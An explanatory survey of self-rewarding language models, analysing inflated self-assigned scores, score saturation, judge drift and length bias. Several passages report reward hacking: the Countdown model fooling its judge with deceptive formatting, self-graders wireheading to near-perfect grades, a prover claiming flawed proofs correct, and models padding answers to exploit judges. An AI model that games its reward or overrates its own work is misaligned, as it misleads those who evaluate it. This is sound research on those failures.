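Wu and colleagues also tried replacing the self-judge with Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model trained separately. After one round, the length-controlled win rate was 24.6%, below the 27.9% for meta-rewarding and slightly below the rate before the loop began. They suspect that Starling favours long answers. An outside judge is not necessarily a better source of training pairs, even though one is needed to measure the gap between self-assigned and outside scores.

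### Did the judges get better?

Yuan and colleagues tested their judge on answers that people had written and ranked for Open Assistant. Before fine-tuning on judging examples, the model agreed with the human ordering of a pair 65.1% of the time. Agreement rose to 78.7% for M₁, 80.4% for M₂ and 81.7% for M₃. Most of the improvement therefore came from the judging examples, which were selected to match human rankings, and two rounds of self-rewarding added 3 points.

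The judge's perfect scores were much less informative. People had ranked 41.5% of the answers that M₁ scored 5 out of 5 as the best for their prompt, compared with 44.3% for M₂ and 43.2% for M₃. Each prompt had 2.85 answers on average, so a random pick would have been the best one about 35% of the time. Some of the other perfect scores may not be mistakes, since two answers to the same prompt can both deserve a 5. But perfect scores picked out people's favorite answer only slightly more often than chance, and they did not improve from M₂ to M₃ even though agreement on pairs rose.

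Another experiment in the same paper suggests that the level of a self-assigned score carries little information. The researchers added 11,254 answers that the model had scored 5 out of 5 to the fine-tuning data as examples to imitate. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. Training on preference pairs, which uses only the difference between two scores, worked far better. This evidence is suggestive at most, because imitating its own good answers may be a weak way for a model to improve even if the scores are accurate.

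Wu and colleagues compared their judges with GPT-4 in two ways, using answers from the starting model. They also compared the judges with the human rankings from Open Assistant. The table gives the rate of agreement for each comparison.

| Judge | Pairs GPT-4 had labelled | Pairs the judge selected | Human rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.95% | 55.80% | 62.81% |
| After judging examples, before the loop | 51.48% | 61.66% | 63.20% |
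| Meta-rewarding, round 1 | 56.54% | 60.06% | 57.73% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 2 | 55.05% | 61.57% | 66.64% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 3 | 58.63% | 63.43% | 63.35% |
| Meta-rewarding, round 4 | 57.44% | 64.50% | 62.96% |
| Self-rewarding, round 4 | 52.97% | 64.44% | 61.48% |

For the labelled-pairs column, GPT-4 compared two answers to each prompt in both orders, and the researchers kept the 170 pairs on which its verdicts matched. Each judge's score is the share of these pairs on which it agreed with GPT-4, counting a tie as half an agreement, so guessing would score 50%. The starting model scored 55.95% and the fourth-round meta-rewarding judge 57.44%. With 170 pairs, each figure has a margin of error of about 7 points, so the judge may not have improved.

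Agreement with GPT-4 rose more when the judge selected the pairs. Each judge scored seven answers to a prompt, and GPT-4 compared the highest-scoring one with the lowest-scoring one. Agreement went from 55.80% for the starting model to 64.50%, but each judge was tested on different pairs. If a later judge's top and bottom answers are further apart in quality, GPT-4 will agree with it more often, even if the judge is no better at comparing answers of similar quality. The test is still relevant to the training signal, because the loop trains on highest-against-lowest pairs. However, the result gives little support to the meta-judge, because ordinary self-rewarding reached 64.44% by the fourth round.

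Agreement with human rankings rose to 66.64% in the second round and then returned to roughly where it began. Wu and colleagues think it probably fell because the model's answers had become less like the human-written ones in the test. A simpler possible explanation is the end of training on judgment pairs, which the judge received only in the first two rounds. Its agreement with people fell as soon as that training stopped. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and a figure that drops 5 points in one round and gains 9 in the next may also be noisy.

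These tests check only how the judge orders answers, so they can't detect inflated scores. But Wu and colleagues found that, after two rounds, the judge's scores for the starting model's answers had moved sharply toward 5. This judge drift widened the gap between self-assigned and outside scores on those answers, whatever their true quality. The result doesn't measure the gap on the answers that each later model wrote.

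### Why can't the gap be computed from these results?

Neither paper, including its appendices, reports the average score each model gave its own answers in each round alongside outside ratings of the same answers. The training loop already produces the self-assigned scores, so averaging them would have taken almost no work. Most of the effort would have gone into collecting outside ratings, on the same 5-point rubric, for a sample of answers from each round.

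The published win rates are no substitute. The Bradley-Terry formula shows why, if we simplify by treating a win rate as the chance of winning a typical comparison. A win rate p then corresponds to a lead in hidden reward over GPT-4 Turbo of

log( p / (1 − p) ).

The lead is −2.20 for M₁ and −1.36 for M₃, so the answers improved by 0.84 units, but the win rates don't show how many rubric points a unit is worth. If a unit were worth half a point, to pick a value for illustration, the outside improvement would be 0.42 points. GPT-4's win rates would be the same whether the model's average score for its own answers rose from 3.6 to 3.9, understating its progress and shrinking the gap by 0.12 points, or from 3.6 to 4.4, widening the gap by 0.38 points.

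Win rates and the gap between self-assigned and outside scores could easily rise together, because the training loop reinforces both real quality and whatever the judge overrates. If GPT-4 overrates some of the same features, the win rate also overstates the improvement. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that using one language model for the reward and another for the final evaluation needs deeper analysis than they gave it.

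The first studies are good evidence that self-rewarding can produce answers that others prefer, but they don't show whether the scores a model gives its own answers rise faster than outside scores.

### What happens when both scores are recorded?

In *Self Rewarding Self Improving*, Simonds, Lopez and colleagues (2025) plotted self-assigned and true rewards during training. They used reinforcement learning instead of preference pairs to train Qwen 2.5 7B on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3, 5 and 7 and a target of 19, for example, one solution is (7 × 3) − 2. A frozen copy of the original model, which saw only the final answer, judged each answer correct or incorrect, and a program also checked each answer.

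The researchers tried four judging prompts, ranging from a simple request to much more explicit instructions. Early in training, the judge rejected nearly all wrong answers under every prompt. Under the three less explicit prompts, the model later found kinds of wrong answer that the judge accepted, often through deceptive formatting or misleading calculations. The average self-assigned reward then rose above the true reward, and the model did poorly on the evaluation. Because the judge was frozen, all of the growth in this gap was unearned gain.

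Under the most explicit prompt, the self-assigned reward followed the true one, and the model improved by about 20% over its starting performance, roughly as much as a model trained on the program's own verdicts. This is a counterexample to the idea that self-judging inevitably inflates scores. However, the researchers arrived at that prompt by repeatedly revising it to reduce false positives, which required knowing which answers were wrong. The design of the judge therefore relied on outside information, even though the training reward did not. On a task without a checker, it would have been much harder to tell the safe prompt from the other three.

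The same group's results on integrals are more ambiguous. On a simple set of problems, the judge accepted about 10% of wrong answers and rejected about 10% of right ones. The false-positive rate rose gradually during training, yet the model kept improving. The outside score was also flawed. The checking program required answers in a particular computer-readable format, which the model often got wrong at first, so the initial score was low even though the model's actual accuracy was 54%. As the formatting improved, the outside score would have risen even without better mathematics, making the gap between self-assigned and outside scores appear to close.

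In a further run, the model wrote its own practice problems and judged its own solutions. It reached 43% on the qualifying exam of the MIT Integration Bee, an 8% improvement, and then levelled off. Simonds and colleagues suspect that the frozen judge limited further progress, and propose updating it along with the writer. But updating the judge can be risky. In the experiment by Zhu and colleagues described earlier, an updated judge did far more damage than a frozen one when the labels were corrupted. Whether freezing or updating is worse probably depends on how accurate the judge is initially.

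The largest published divergence is on school maths, where Zhou found that the share of answers the model passed when judging itself rose from 72% to 94% while accuracy stayed near 20%.

Freezing the judge doesn't make a self-assigned reward safe, as the three failed Countdown prompts show. *RLVP* (2026) reports a related failure with agents that must follow rules, such as reading a file before overwriting it. In one set of experiments, a critic built from the same model caught every violation that a programmed rule caught, but it had a false-alarm rate of about 6%. Training with the programmed rule worked in every run, while training with the critic achieved nothing. A frozen critic failed in the same way, so the researchers attribute the failure to the false alarms rather than to changes in the critic. A judge can look accurate in an offline test and still be useless as a reward.

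### Do later loops reproduce the outside gains?

Some later studies track only the outside score over several rounds, and their results are more mixed than those of the founding papers. In *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025), ordinary self-rewarding is the baseline for a new method and achieves only limited gains. In one setting, its length-controlled win rate fell from 26.74% to 24.01% over the rounds. If the model's scores for its own answers held steady during such a decline, the gap between those scores and the outside score would grow.

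In *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested ordinary self-rewarding on mathematics problems with answer keys. Between M₁ and M₄, a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy over six benchmarks rose from 51.9% to 53.1%. A 72-billion-parameter model's average rose from 57.1% to 58.7%, then fell to 55.8% in the final round. Nearly all of that fall came from two small competition tests, on which the model solved about six fewer problems than in the round before. Ordinary self-rewarding therefore probably had little effect on mathematical accuracy.

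Their own method has the model compare individual steps of a solution instead of scoring the whole. With this method, average accuracy rose from 51.3% to 55.7% for the smaller model and from 55.9% to 60.6% for the larger one. The models' judging did not measurably improve. On 500 comparisons of reasoning steps, accuracy stayed around 92% for the smaller model and between 95% and 96% for the larger. The correct verdicts in this test were those on which a trained reward model and OpenAI's o1 agreed, not human judgments.

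A judge that only compares steps gives no score out of 5 that could be inflated, so the gap defined earlier can't be calculated for it. We can only measure how often it picks the wrong step. Comparing steps may be an advantage in mathematics. When Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-4o as a judge, its agreement with people was 0.88 when it compared steps but only 0.32 when it scored whole solutions. The average score a model gives its own long mathematical solutions may therefore be a poor measurement even before training distorts it.

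### Can training penalise the gap itself?

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, a report from the Chinese company DeepSeek, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained one model to write mathematical proofs and another, the verifier, to grade them. The verifier initially learned from proofs that mathematicians had scored 0, 0.5 or 1. When the researchers asked the proof-writing model to write a proof and assess it in the same response, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

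They responded by making accurate self-assessment part of the reward. Let s be the verifier's score for a proof, s′ the score that the writer gives it, and m a grade for the quality of the written self-assessment. If the response follows the required format, the reward is

R = 0.76 · s + 0.24 · (1 − |s′ − s|) · m.

The term |s′ − s| is the size of the gap on a single proof. A model that writes a worthless proof (s = 0) with a well-written assessment (m = 1) gets a reward of 0 if it claims a perfect score and 0.24 if it admits that the proof fails. A correct proof with an accurate assessment gets the full reward of 1. The model thus gains by acknowledging errors, but gains more by fixing them. In the self-rewarding loop of Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, the model isn't penalized for overrating an answer, and doing so may get that answer chosen as the preferred one.

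After training, the model made 32 separate attempts at each of a set of problems shortlisted for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. The verifier scored the proofs the model rated highest significantly above the model's average proof, so the model could evidently tell its better proofs from its worse ones. This is again a test of ordering, and the verifier is not fully an outside judge because it also supplied the training reward. If the verifier overrates some kind of proof, the reward formula rewards the model for overrating it too.

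Mathematicians checked the model's highest-scoring proofs from a larger search and found that it had solved five of the six problems from the 2025 Olympiad. When it failed to solve a problem completely, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. The model therefore probably did not grossly overrate the proofs that the experts saw. But Shao and colleagues do not publish self-assigned and expert scores for the same proofs across training rounds, so we don't know how much of the original gap the penalty removed.

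## Why do self-assigned scores crowd at the top of the scale?

Score saturation is the crowding of scores at or near the maximum, where a judge can no longer separate good answers from better ones. The clearest case in a self-rewarding loop is meta-rewarding, in which the model also acts as a meta-judge, choosing between its own judgments, and trains on those choices. In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models*, Wu and colleagues found that the meta-judge picked the judgment with the higher score 63.04% of the time in the first round and 97.68% in the second, after one round of training. Over two rounds, the judge's average score for a fixed set of answers rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5.

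### How meta-rewarding pushes scores up

The scores rise through feedback between the judge and the meta-judge, which share all their parameters. The method does not instruct the judge to give high scores.

1. Suppose that five of an answer's eleven scores are 5s and six are 4s. The meta-judge leans toward the higher score, so the winning judgment is usually a 5 and the losing one a 4.
2. DPO makes judgments like the winner more likely, so the judge gives more 5s, to other answers as well as this one.
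3. The same update changes the meta-judge. In the next round it leans further toward high scores, and the new pairs push the judge harder in the same direction.

Picking a single winner amplifies the preference for higher scores. Each judgment is in 20 comparisons. If a 5 beats a 4 63% of the time and equal scores split evenly, a 5 wins 11.6 comparisons on average and a 4 wins 8.7. By a rough calculation, the winner among the eleven judgments is then a 5 about 90% of the time.

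Wu and colleagues report the jump to 97.68% without explaining it. The shared parameters are a likely reason, since training a model to write generous judgments may also make it choose them. For the meta-judge's choices to be correct, the judge would have to have been so harsh that the lower of two scores was wrong almost every time. That is hard to believe because, when two judgments gave the same score, the meta-judge picked the one shown first 87.75% of the time, up from 47.79%. Wu and colleagues weighted the results to correct for position but had no similar correction for the score.

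The average score rose from 4.1 to 4.7 because the judge drifted, not because the answers improved. Each version of the judge scored the same answers, seven per test prompt, all written by the original Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and scored each one eleven times. The rise covered two thirds of the distance to the maximum score of 5. Without outside scores on the same rubric, we can't be sure that 4.7 is too high, but a meta-judge that nearly always chose the higher score is unlikely to have led the judge to the correct average.

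The judge kept some ability to tell answers apart. The rubric asks for whole points, but after two rounds the judge often gave scores such as 4.5, 4.75 and 4.9, and Wu and colleagues observe that these still separate answers of different quality. They also write that saturation reduced the judge's ability to discriminate, which their measurements support only in part. The judge's rank correlation with people fell from 0.32 before the loop to 0.21 after the first round, then rose to 0.38 after the second, when its scores were crowded near the top.

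### What the ceiling hides

Self-assigned scores are capped at 5, so the gap between them and outside scores can't exceed 5 − e(t), where e(t) is the outside score in round t. Once every self-assigned score is 5, the gap changes only when the outside score does, and any real improvement shrinks it.

In the invented example below, a model judges its own answers, and the score it would give them without an upper limit keeps rising past the top of the scale. For simplicity, all answers in a round get the same score.

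| Round | Score if the scale had no limit | Recorded score | Outside score | Real overrating | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 5.2 | 5.0 | 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 5.8 | 5.0 | 4.4 | 1.4 | 0.6 |

The measured gap is the same at the end as at the start, although the overrating has more than doubled. In practice, the overrating hidden by the ceiling would appear as full marks for answers with increasingly serious flaws. The ceiling also distorts estimates of how much of the gap's growth comes from judge drift and how much from unearned gain. If a frozen judge from round 1 already gives an average of 4.8 out of 5, its average for later answers can rise by at most 0.2, however well those answers exploit its weaknesses.

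Africa and Ting (2025), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, drove a model's self-assigned grades to the top of the scale more directly. They trained two small models to write an answer and then grade it, with the grade as the reward. A perfect grade therefore brought the highest reward, however good or bad the answer was. When Llama-3.1-8B summarised news articles this way, its grades levelled off at about 0.95 out of 1 while the outside score stayed near 0.05. From then on, a plot of the gap between the two scores would be flat, and someone who saw only that part might conclude that the model's self-assessment was stable.

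In another version of the experiment, the model still graded itself but trained on the outside score. Its grades for summaries exceeded the outside scores by about 0.55, compared with 0.92 when the grade was the reward. Part of the 0.55 is probably a mismatch of scales. The outside score was ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and even a model trained directly on it reached only about 0.20. The difference between 0.92 and 0.55 is better evidence that rewarding the grade inflates it, because both versions used the same scales. A self-rewarding loop doesn't reward the model in this way for the grades it gives, so the experiment is a poor guide to how quickly grades in such a loop would saturate.

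Quality can also collapse while the reward is near its maximum. In *GRRM*, Yang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a translation model using a separate judge that scored each translation individually. The reward rose quickly to near its maximum and then levelled off. Another judge, which was also given human reference translations, scored the model's translations from English into seven other languages at 65.7 out of 100 before this training and 8.2 after it. The model had started answering in English instead of the target language.

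Outside scores can also crowd at the top of the scale. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) describes a team whose judge barely distinguished the newer, cheaper models it was considering for writing summaries. On three public benchmarks, every model averaged at least 9.972 out of 10 for avoiding hallucination, and the widest spread among five models on any one measure was 0.412 points. If the self-judge and the outside judge both give nearly everything full marks, the gap between their scores will be close to zero regardless of how good the answers are.

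### How ties use up the training signal

Crowding at the top of the scale also reduces the training data, because a prompt yields no preference pair if all its answers get the same score. Suppose a model writes seven answers per prompt, as in meta-rewarding, and each independently gets the maximum score with probability p. The chance that all seven tie at the top is p⁷.

| Chance of the maximum, p | All seven tie | At least two share the maximum | Pairs from 5,000 prompts |
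|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1% | 94% | about 4,960 |
| 0.9 | 48% | over 99% | about 2,610 |
| 0.95 | 70% | over 99% | about 1,510 |

As p rises, the number of pairs falls slowly at first and then quickly. Moving p from 0.9 to 0.95 changes the average score only slightly but removes about 40% of the remaining pairs. Ties for the top score become common much earlier. At p = 0.5, nearly every prompt still has a pair, but in 94% of prompts two or more answers share the top score, so the winner has to be chosen some other way. Meta-rewarding uses the shortest of the tied answers.

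Real answers to the same prompt aren't independent, which makes ties more common. If half the prompts are so easy that every answer gets the maximum, and each answer has an 80% chance of getting it on the other half, the average chance is still 90%, but all seven answers would tie in 60% of prompts instead of 48%.

Averaging several judgments breaks most of these ties, though it doesn't necessarily restore the lost information. If each judgment has a 90% chance of being a 5 and is otherwise a 4, regardless of the answer's quality, seven answers with eleven judgments each will all average exactly 5 for only 0.03% of prompts. Almost every prompt would yield a pair, but the score differences would be noise. A single 4 among the 77 judgments is enough for an answer to be rejected, and DPO gives the resulting pair the same initial weight as one whose answers differ by 3 points. Counting the discarded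 prompts can therefore overstate how well a saturated judge distinguishes good answers from bad ones.

### Many judges start near the top

Judges often give very high scores even before any self-rewarding. In the translation study, Yang and colleagues measured the saturation rate, the share of answers that receive the highest allowed score, on seven datasets. When the models scored translations one at a time, the rate ranged from 28.24% to 64.02% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 18.58% to 47.41% for DeepSeek-R1.

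Showing the judge all the translations of a sentence together reduced these ranges to 22.04–39.63% and 3.41–13.12%, and made the judges more accurate. On a set of difficult sentences, Gemini's accuracy at recognising an expert's translation next to a weaker model's rose from 51.26% to 88.89%. Scoring answers together is therefore attractive for building preference pairs. It is less useful for measuring the gap, because each score then reflects how an answer compares with the others in its group, and a 5 in one group may not mean the same as a 5 in another.

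Scoring by comparison can also fail. *QUEST*, a project to train research agents, first scored reports one at a time against a rubric, and about half the scores came out near the maximum. *QUEST* (2026) attributes this to having nothing to compare each report with. The developers then compared each report with one from a stronger model, but their own model lost almost every time, so the scores fell toward zero.

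A small model used as a judge without any training for the job produced the most extreme figures. In *Correct Is Not Enough*, Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a planner, a model that writes out reasoning for a second model to follow. In one version, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored the reasoning and gave full marks to 573 of 600 samples. At that rate, with seven independently scored answers per prompt, all seven would tie on about 72% of prompts. The resulting system solved 51.5% of programming problems, compared with 54.9% for a version that used a reward model trained to detect flawed reasoning.

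Judges also differ in how much of the scale they use. Son, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging What We Cannot Solve*, had several models score the same solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. Two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI spread their scores widely, while two Qwen3 models, especially the larger one, mostly gave scores near 10. Yet with 64 judgments averaged per solution, the larger Qwen3 model scored a correct solution above a wrong one 69.5% of the time, about as often as the smaller GPT-OSS model (69.0%), with ties counted as half. The solution Qwen3 scored highest was correct less often, in 62.6% of cases compared with 72.1% for GPT-OSS. This is roughly what one would expect when scores crowd near 10, because the crowding blurs differences among the top answers first.

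A high saturation rate, meaning a large share of full marks, doesn't show that self-rewarding made a judge more lenient, because the judge may have been lenient from the start. A rise in the rate is more informative, but only if the judge is scoring the same answers. *ConRub-Med* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on medical questions with a separate judge that never changed. In this kind of training, any rise in the rate must come from changes in the answers. Either the answers improved or the model learned what the judge rewards, and the saturation rate can't distinguish between the two.

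### When the answers themselves become alike

Scores may also bunch together because the answers differ little. In *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran ordinary self-rewarding on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and had GPT-4o-mini score the chosen and rejected answers with the same 5-point rubric. The gap between the chosen and rejected answers' scores shrank ninefold. The model's internal representations of the paired answers, which are lists of numbers, also became more similar.

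GPT-4o-mini stayed the same throughout, so drift in the outside judge can't explain the shrinkage. The self-judge might have become worse at finding the best and worst answers, or GPT-4o-mini's scores might have neared their ceiling as the answers improved. The more similar representations suggest that the answers themselves converged. Having the outside judge score all seven answers to each prompt would be a stronger test. If those scores still varied widely while the chosen and rejected answers scored alike, the cause would be the self-judge's poor selection.

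Convergence weakens DPO in a different way from saturated scores. The gradient gives the direction and size of each training update. For one pair it is

∇L = −β · (1 − σ(r̂)) · [ ∇log π(winner) − ∇log π(loser) ],

where r̂ is the winner's implicit reward minus the loser's. The factor 1 − σ(r̂) lies between 0 and 1. It equals 0.5 at the start of a round, when the model is identical to its reference model and r̂ is zero. The bracket contains the change that would make the winner more probable, minus the change that would make the loser more probable. If the two answers are near-paraphrases, these changes are almost the same and nearly cancel. Wang and colleagues prove that the size of the bracket is at most a constant times the distance between the two representations, so the update vanishes as that distance goes to zero.

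The self-assigned scores do not appear in this formula. A saturated judge affects DPO by changing which pairs are formed and which answer in each pair is preferred, while convergence shrinks the update from each pair. The two effects are harder to separate in group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the reinforcement learning method used in several of the studies above. GRPO rewards each answer according to how far its score is above or below the average for its prompt, so equal scores remove the training signal even if the answers are very different.

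The model in the experiment hadn't reached the limit the theorem describes. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 rose in every round, from 10.99% after the first to 19.69% after the fourth, so training may have weakened but hadn't stopped working. Wang and colleagues then took the rejected answer from the original model whenever that model's worst answer scored lower than the current model's worst. With this change alone, the win rate after four rounds reached 29.06%. The larger contrast between chosen and rejected answers evidently helped, although pairing a new model's answer with an old model's may teach less about fine differences between good answers.

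### How to tell the causes apart

The most useful precaution is to keep a fixed set of answers of known quality and rescore it with every new version of the judge. Together with outside scores for the new answers, these scores let researchers tell apart the main explanations for the crowding.

| Cause | Fixed answers, self-judge | New answers, self-judge | New answers, outside judge |
|---|---|---|---|
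| More lenient judge | More scores at the maximum | More scores at the maximum | No change |
| Better answers | No change | More scores at the maximum | Higher average |
| Answers that exploit the judge | No change | More scores at the maximum | No improvement |
| Converging answers | No change | Smaller differences | Smaller differences |

Several of these can happen at once, so the sizes of the changes matter as well as their directions. The simplest statistic is the share of scores at the maximum. It should ideally be reported for single judgments as well as averages, because averaging can hide the fact that a judge gives full marks nine times out of ten.

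Score variance, which measures how widely scores spread around their average, may fall partly because the mean moves closer to the top of the scale. On a scale from 0 to 5, the variance can't exceed m(5 − m), where m is the mean score. This limit is 3.69 when the mean is 4.1 and 1.41 when it is 4.7. As with correlation, the variance among answers to the same prompt is the relevant one for training.

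The tie rate should include ties for first place as well as complete ties. Studies that don't report it sometimes give enough information to work it out. If A is a judge's rate of agreement with ties counted as half, and W is its rate after removing the ties, then

tie rate = 1 − (A − 0.5) / (W − 0.5).

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* gives both rates. For answers that people had ranked, these rates imply that the judge tied about 10% of pairs before the loop, 35% after the first round and 9% after the second. The fall in the second round is consistent with fractional scores restoring some detail. But for pairs of answers from the original model, the same calculation gives 17%, 10% and 23%. Because the test sets are small and the two patterns differ, these results don't establish that the judge steadily became worse at telling answers apart.

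The best measure of discrimination is the chance that a good answer outscores a flawed one, counting ties as half. A judge that gives every answer the same score gets 0.5. Suppose a judge gives four good answers 5, 4, 4 and 4, and four flawed ones 4, 3, 3 and 2. Its discrimination is 0.91. If it adds one point to every score, capped at 5, its average rises from 3.6 to 4.5 but its discrimination falls only to 0.88. If it adds another point, the average reaches 4.9 and discrimination drops to 0.63. A judge can therefore inflate its scores at first with little effect on its rankings, then lose most of its usefulness after a small further rise.

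One way to build the fixed set is to follow Han and colleagues, who inserted specific errors into correct reasoning, such as an arithmetic slip, a wrong operation or a missing case. On held-out mathematics problems, their trained reward model gave the correct versions an average of 0.933 and the flawed ones 0.273, and ranked 99.15% of the pairs correctly. A set made only of such errors might be too easy for a self-rewarding loop, because the judge could still catch a wrong sum long after it had stopped distinguishing good explanations from excellent ones. The set should also include strong answers that people have ranked against one another, since the ceiling affects those comparisons first.

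## Does growing response length reveal a growing gap?

Answers in a self-rewarding loop often get longer from round to round, and length is easy to measure. In the experiment by Yuan and colleagues, answers to the AlpacaEval prompts averaged 1,092 characters for M₁, 1,552 for M₂ and 2,552 for M₃. The researchers note that length may have contributed to the rising win rates. If judges overrate long answers, growth like this could be an early sign that the gap between self-assigned and outside scores is widening, but it could also have harmless causes.

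### How a small preference compounds

Even a slight preference for length can have a large effect, because the loop trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt. Suppose a judge's scores have a correlation of only 0.2 with length among answers to the same prompt, and that scores and lengths are normally distributed. Of two answers picked at random, the higher-scoring one is longer about 56% of the time. The highest-scoring of four answers is longer than the lowest-scoring about 62% of the time, and with seven answers this rises to about 65%. DPO then makes the next batch longer, and the judge compares those longer answers with one another, so the same preference increases length again.

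A rubric can unintentionally create a preference for longer answers. The rubric in the founding studies gives points for coverage, and a longer answer has more chances to earn them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a training run in which answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. It also found that longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, while length had almost no relation to criteria that require something to be absent. Longer answers also make more claims, any of which may be wrong.

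Some of the growth may come from DPO rather than the self-judge. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that ordinary DPO made answers 10% to 40% longer. In Yuan and colleagues' experiment, answers grew 42% in the first round of self-rewarding and 64% in the second. Repeating DPO can lengthen answers even more than that. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that three rounds without a length penalty produced answers nearly three times as long as GPT-4's, with meaningless repetition.

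### Why length is ambiguous

Longer answers are sometimes better, so a judge that prefers them may be right. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tests whether judges respond to length or content by pairing a complete answer with either a padded version or a truncated one. A judge that responds to content will choose the complete answer in both pairs, whereas one that responds only to length will choose the padded version over it. Three of the five judges favoured the padded answers, but they also nearly always rated truncated answers as worse. Claude slightly penalised padding and preferred the complete answer to the truncated one 96% of the time.

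*PRIMEAPE* (2026) defines length bias as the judge's preference for the longer answer minus people's preference for it on the same comparisons. This avoids counting a preference for useful detail as bias, but it also leaves out any overrating of length that people share with the judge.

Training can lengthen answers and improve them at the same time. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with a reward model on open-ended prompts wrote longer answers, but adjusting for length and formatting lowered their win rates by only 2.4 to 2.9 points and left their ranking unchanged. *How2Everything* (2026) gives a more worrying example. A Qwen model scored 48.6 on a benchmark for writing instructions when training rewarded it for staying near a reference length. Without that reward, it scored 67.0 and its answers were about 50% longer. *How2Everything* describes this as exploitation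 of the judge, though the scores alone can't show how much of the increase the longer answers deserved.

Outside judges may share the self-judge's preference, and then both scores rise together. Suppose that each doubling of length adds a points of undeserved credit to the self-assigned score and c points to the outside score. The measured gap grows by

(a − c) · log₂(L₃ / L₁),

where L₁ and L₃ are the average lengths in rounds 1 and 3. The lengths in Yuan and colleagues' experiment amount to 1.22 doublings. If a were 0.4 and c were 0.3, the self-assigned score would rise by 0.49 undeserved points, but the measured gap would grow by only 0.12. With equal preferences it would not grow at all.

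How strongly current judges prefer longer answers seems to depend on the task and how the preference is measured. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared medical answers to the same question and found that answers twice as long scored 0.59 higher on the rubric, though some of that difference may reflect better answers. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, but cautions that the result may not extend to other rubrics and tasks.

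### Adjusting win rates for length

The length-controlled win rate is meant to remove this preference from an outside judge's verdicts. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how easily length could move the ordinary win rate. They asked the benchmark's baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, to be either concise or as detailed as possible. Its win rate against its standard answers was 22.9% when concise and 64.3% when detailed. In the hidden-reward units used earlier, that is a swing of 1.80, more than twice the improvement from M₁ to M₃. Some of the swing may not be bias, because concise answers can leave out useful content. But M₁'s answers were about half as long as the baseline's, and M₃'s were about a quarter longer than the baseline's, so length could account for a good part of the rise in their raw win rates.

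The adjustment fits a model of the judge's choices:

P(model's answer wins) = σ( m + φ · tanh(Δ / SD) + d ).

Here m is the model's quality relative to the baseline, Δ is how much longer its answer is than the baseline's, and SD is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts. The coefficient φ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts, and d accounts for differences in prompt difficulty. The tanh function levels off, so each further increase in length matters less. After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all prompts. This estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

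For example, let m be −0.6, φ be 0.8 and d be zero. If an answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.61 and the chance of winning is about 50%. Removing the length term lowers the chance to 35%.

This adjustment narrowed GPT-4 Turbo's range from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's model rankings and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Chatbot Arena voters may also prefer longer responses, so the higher correlation is only partial evidence that the adjustment removed the length bias.

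The method does not correct other biases, such as a preference for lists or for the judge's own style. It can also remove deserved credit, because it treats an answer that is longer for a good reason the same as a padded one. If nearly all of a model's answers are longer than the baseline's, the estimate for equal lengths is an extrapolation. Even a perfect adjustment would correct only the outside comparison, not the model's inflated scores for its own long answers.

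### A length rule inside the loop

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* acts earlier, when the loop chooses its training pairs. Wu and colleagues attribute the growth in length to the judge's bias, and their rule treats answers with similar scores as equally good. A parameter ρ sets how wide a band of scores counts as similar. If S_max and S_min are the highest and lowest scores for a prompt, the winner is the shortest answer scoring at least

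(1 − ρ) · S_max + ρ · S_min,

and the loser is the longest answer scoring at most

(1 − ρ) · S_min + ρ · S_max.

With scores from 4.0 to 4.8 and ρ = 0.4, the thresholds are 4.48 and 4.32. These seven invented answers show the effect.

| Answer | Score | Characters |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4.8 | 2,600 |
| B | 4.7 | 2,300 |
| C | 4.5 | 1,700 |
| D | 4.4 | 1,500 |
| E | 4.3 | 2,400 |
| F | 4.1 | 1,600 |
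| G | 4.0 | 1,400 |

Choosing by score alone would pair A with G and teach the model to write longer answers. The rule instead pairs C with E, and the winner, C, is 700 characters shorter. But their scores differ by only 0.2, compared with 0.8 for A and G, so the worse answer is more likely to have won because of noise in the judge's scores.

Wu and colleagues tested the rule by varying ρ in the fourth round of ordinary self-rewarding. All versions started from the same third-round model, whose answers averaged 1,967 characters.

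| Round 4 setting | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Mean characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ρ = 0 (no rule) | 36.11% | 34.68% | 2,063 |
| ρ = 0.1 | 35.37% | 35.49% | 2,005 |
| ρ = 0.3 | 31.95% | 35.83% | 1,806 |

Without the rule, the raw win rate is higher than at ρ = 0.1 and the length-controlled win rate is lower, but both differences are under one point, which is small for a benchmark of 805 prompts. Raising ρ from 0.1 to 0.3 is more informative, because the raw win rate falls by 3.4 points while the length-controlled rate hardly changes. GPT-4, the outside judge, evidently gave the longer answers credit that the length adjustment removes.

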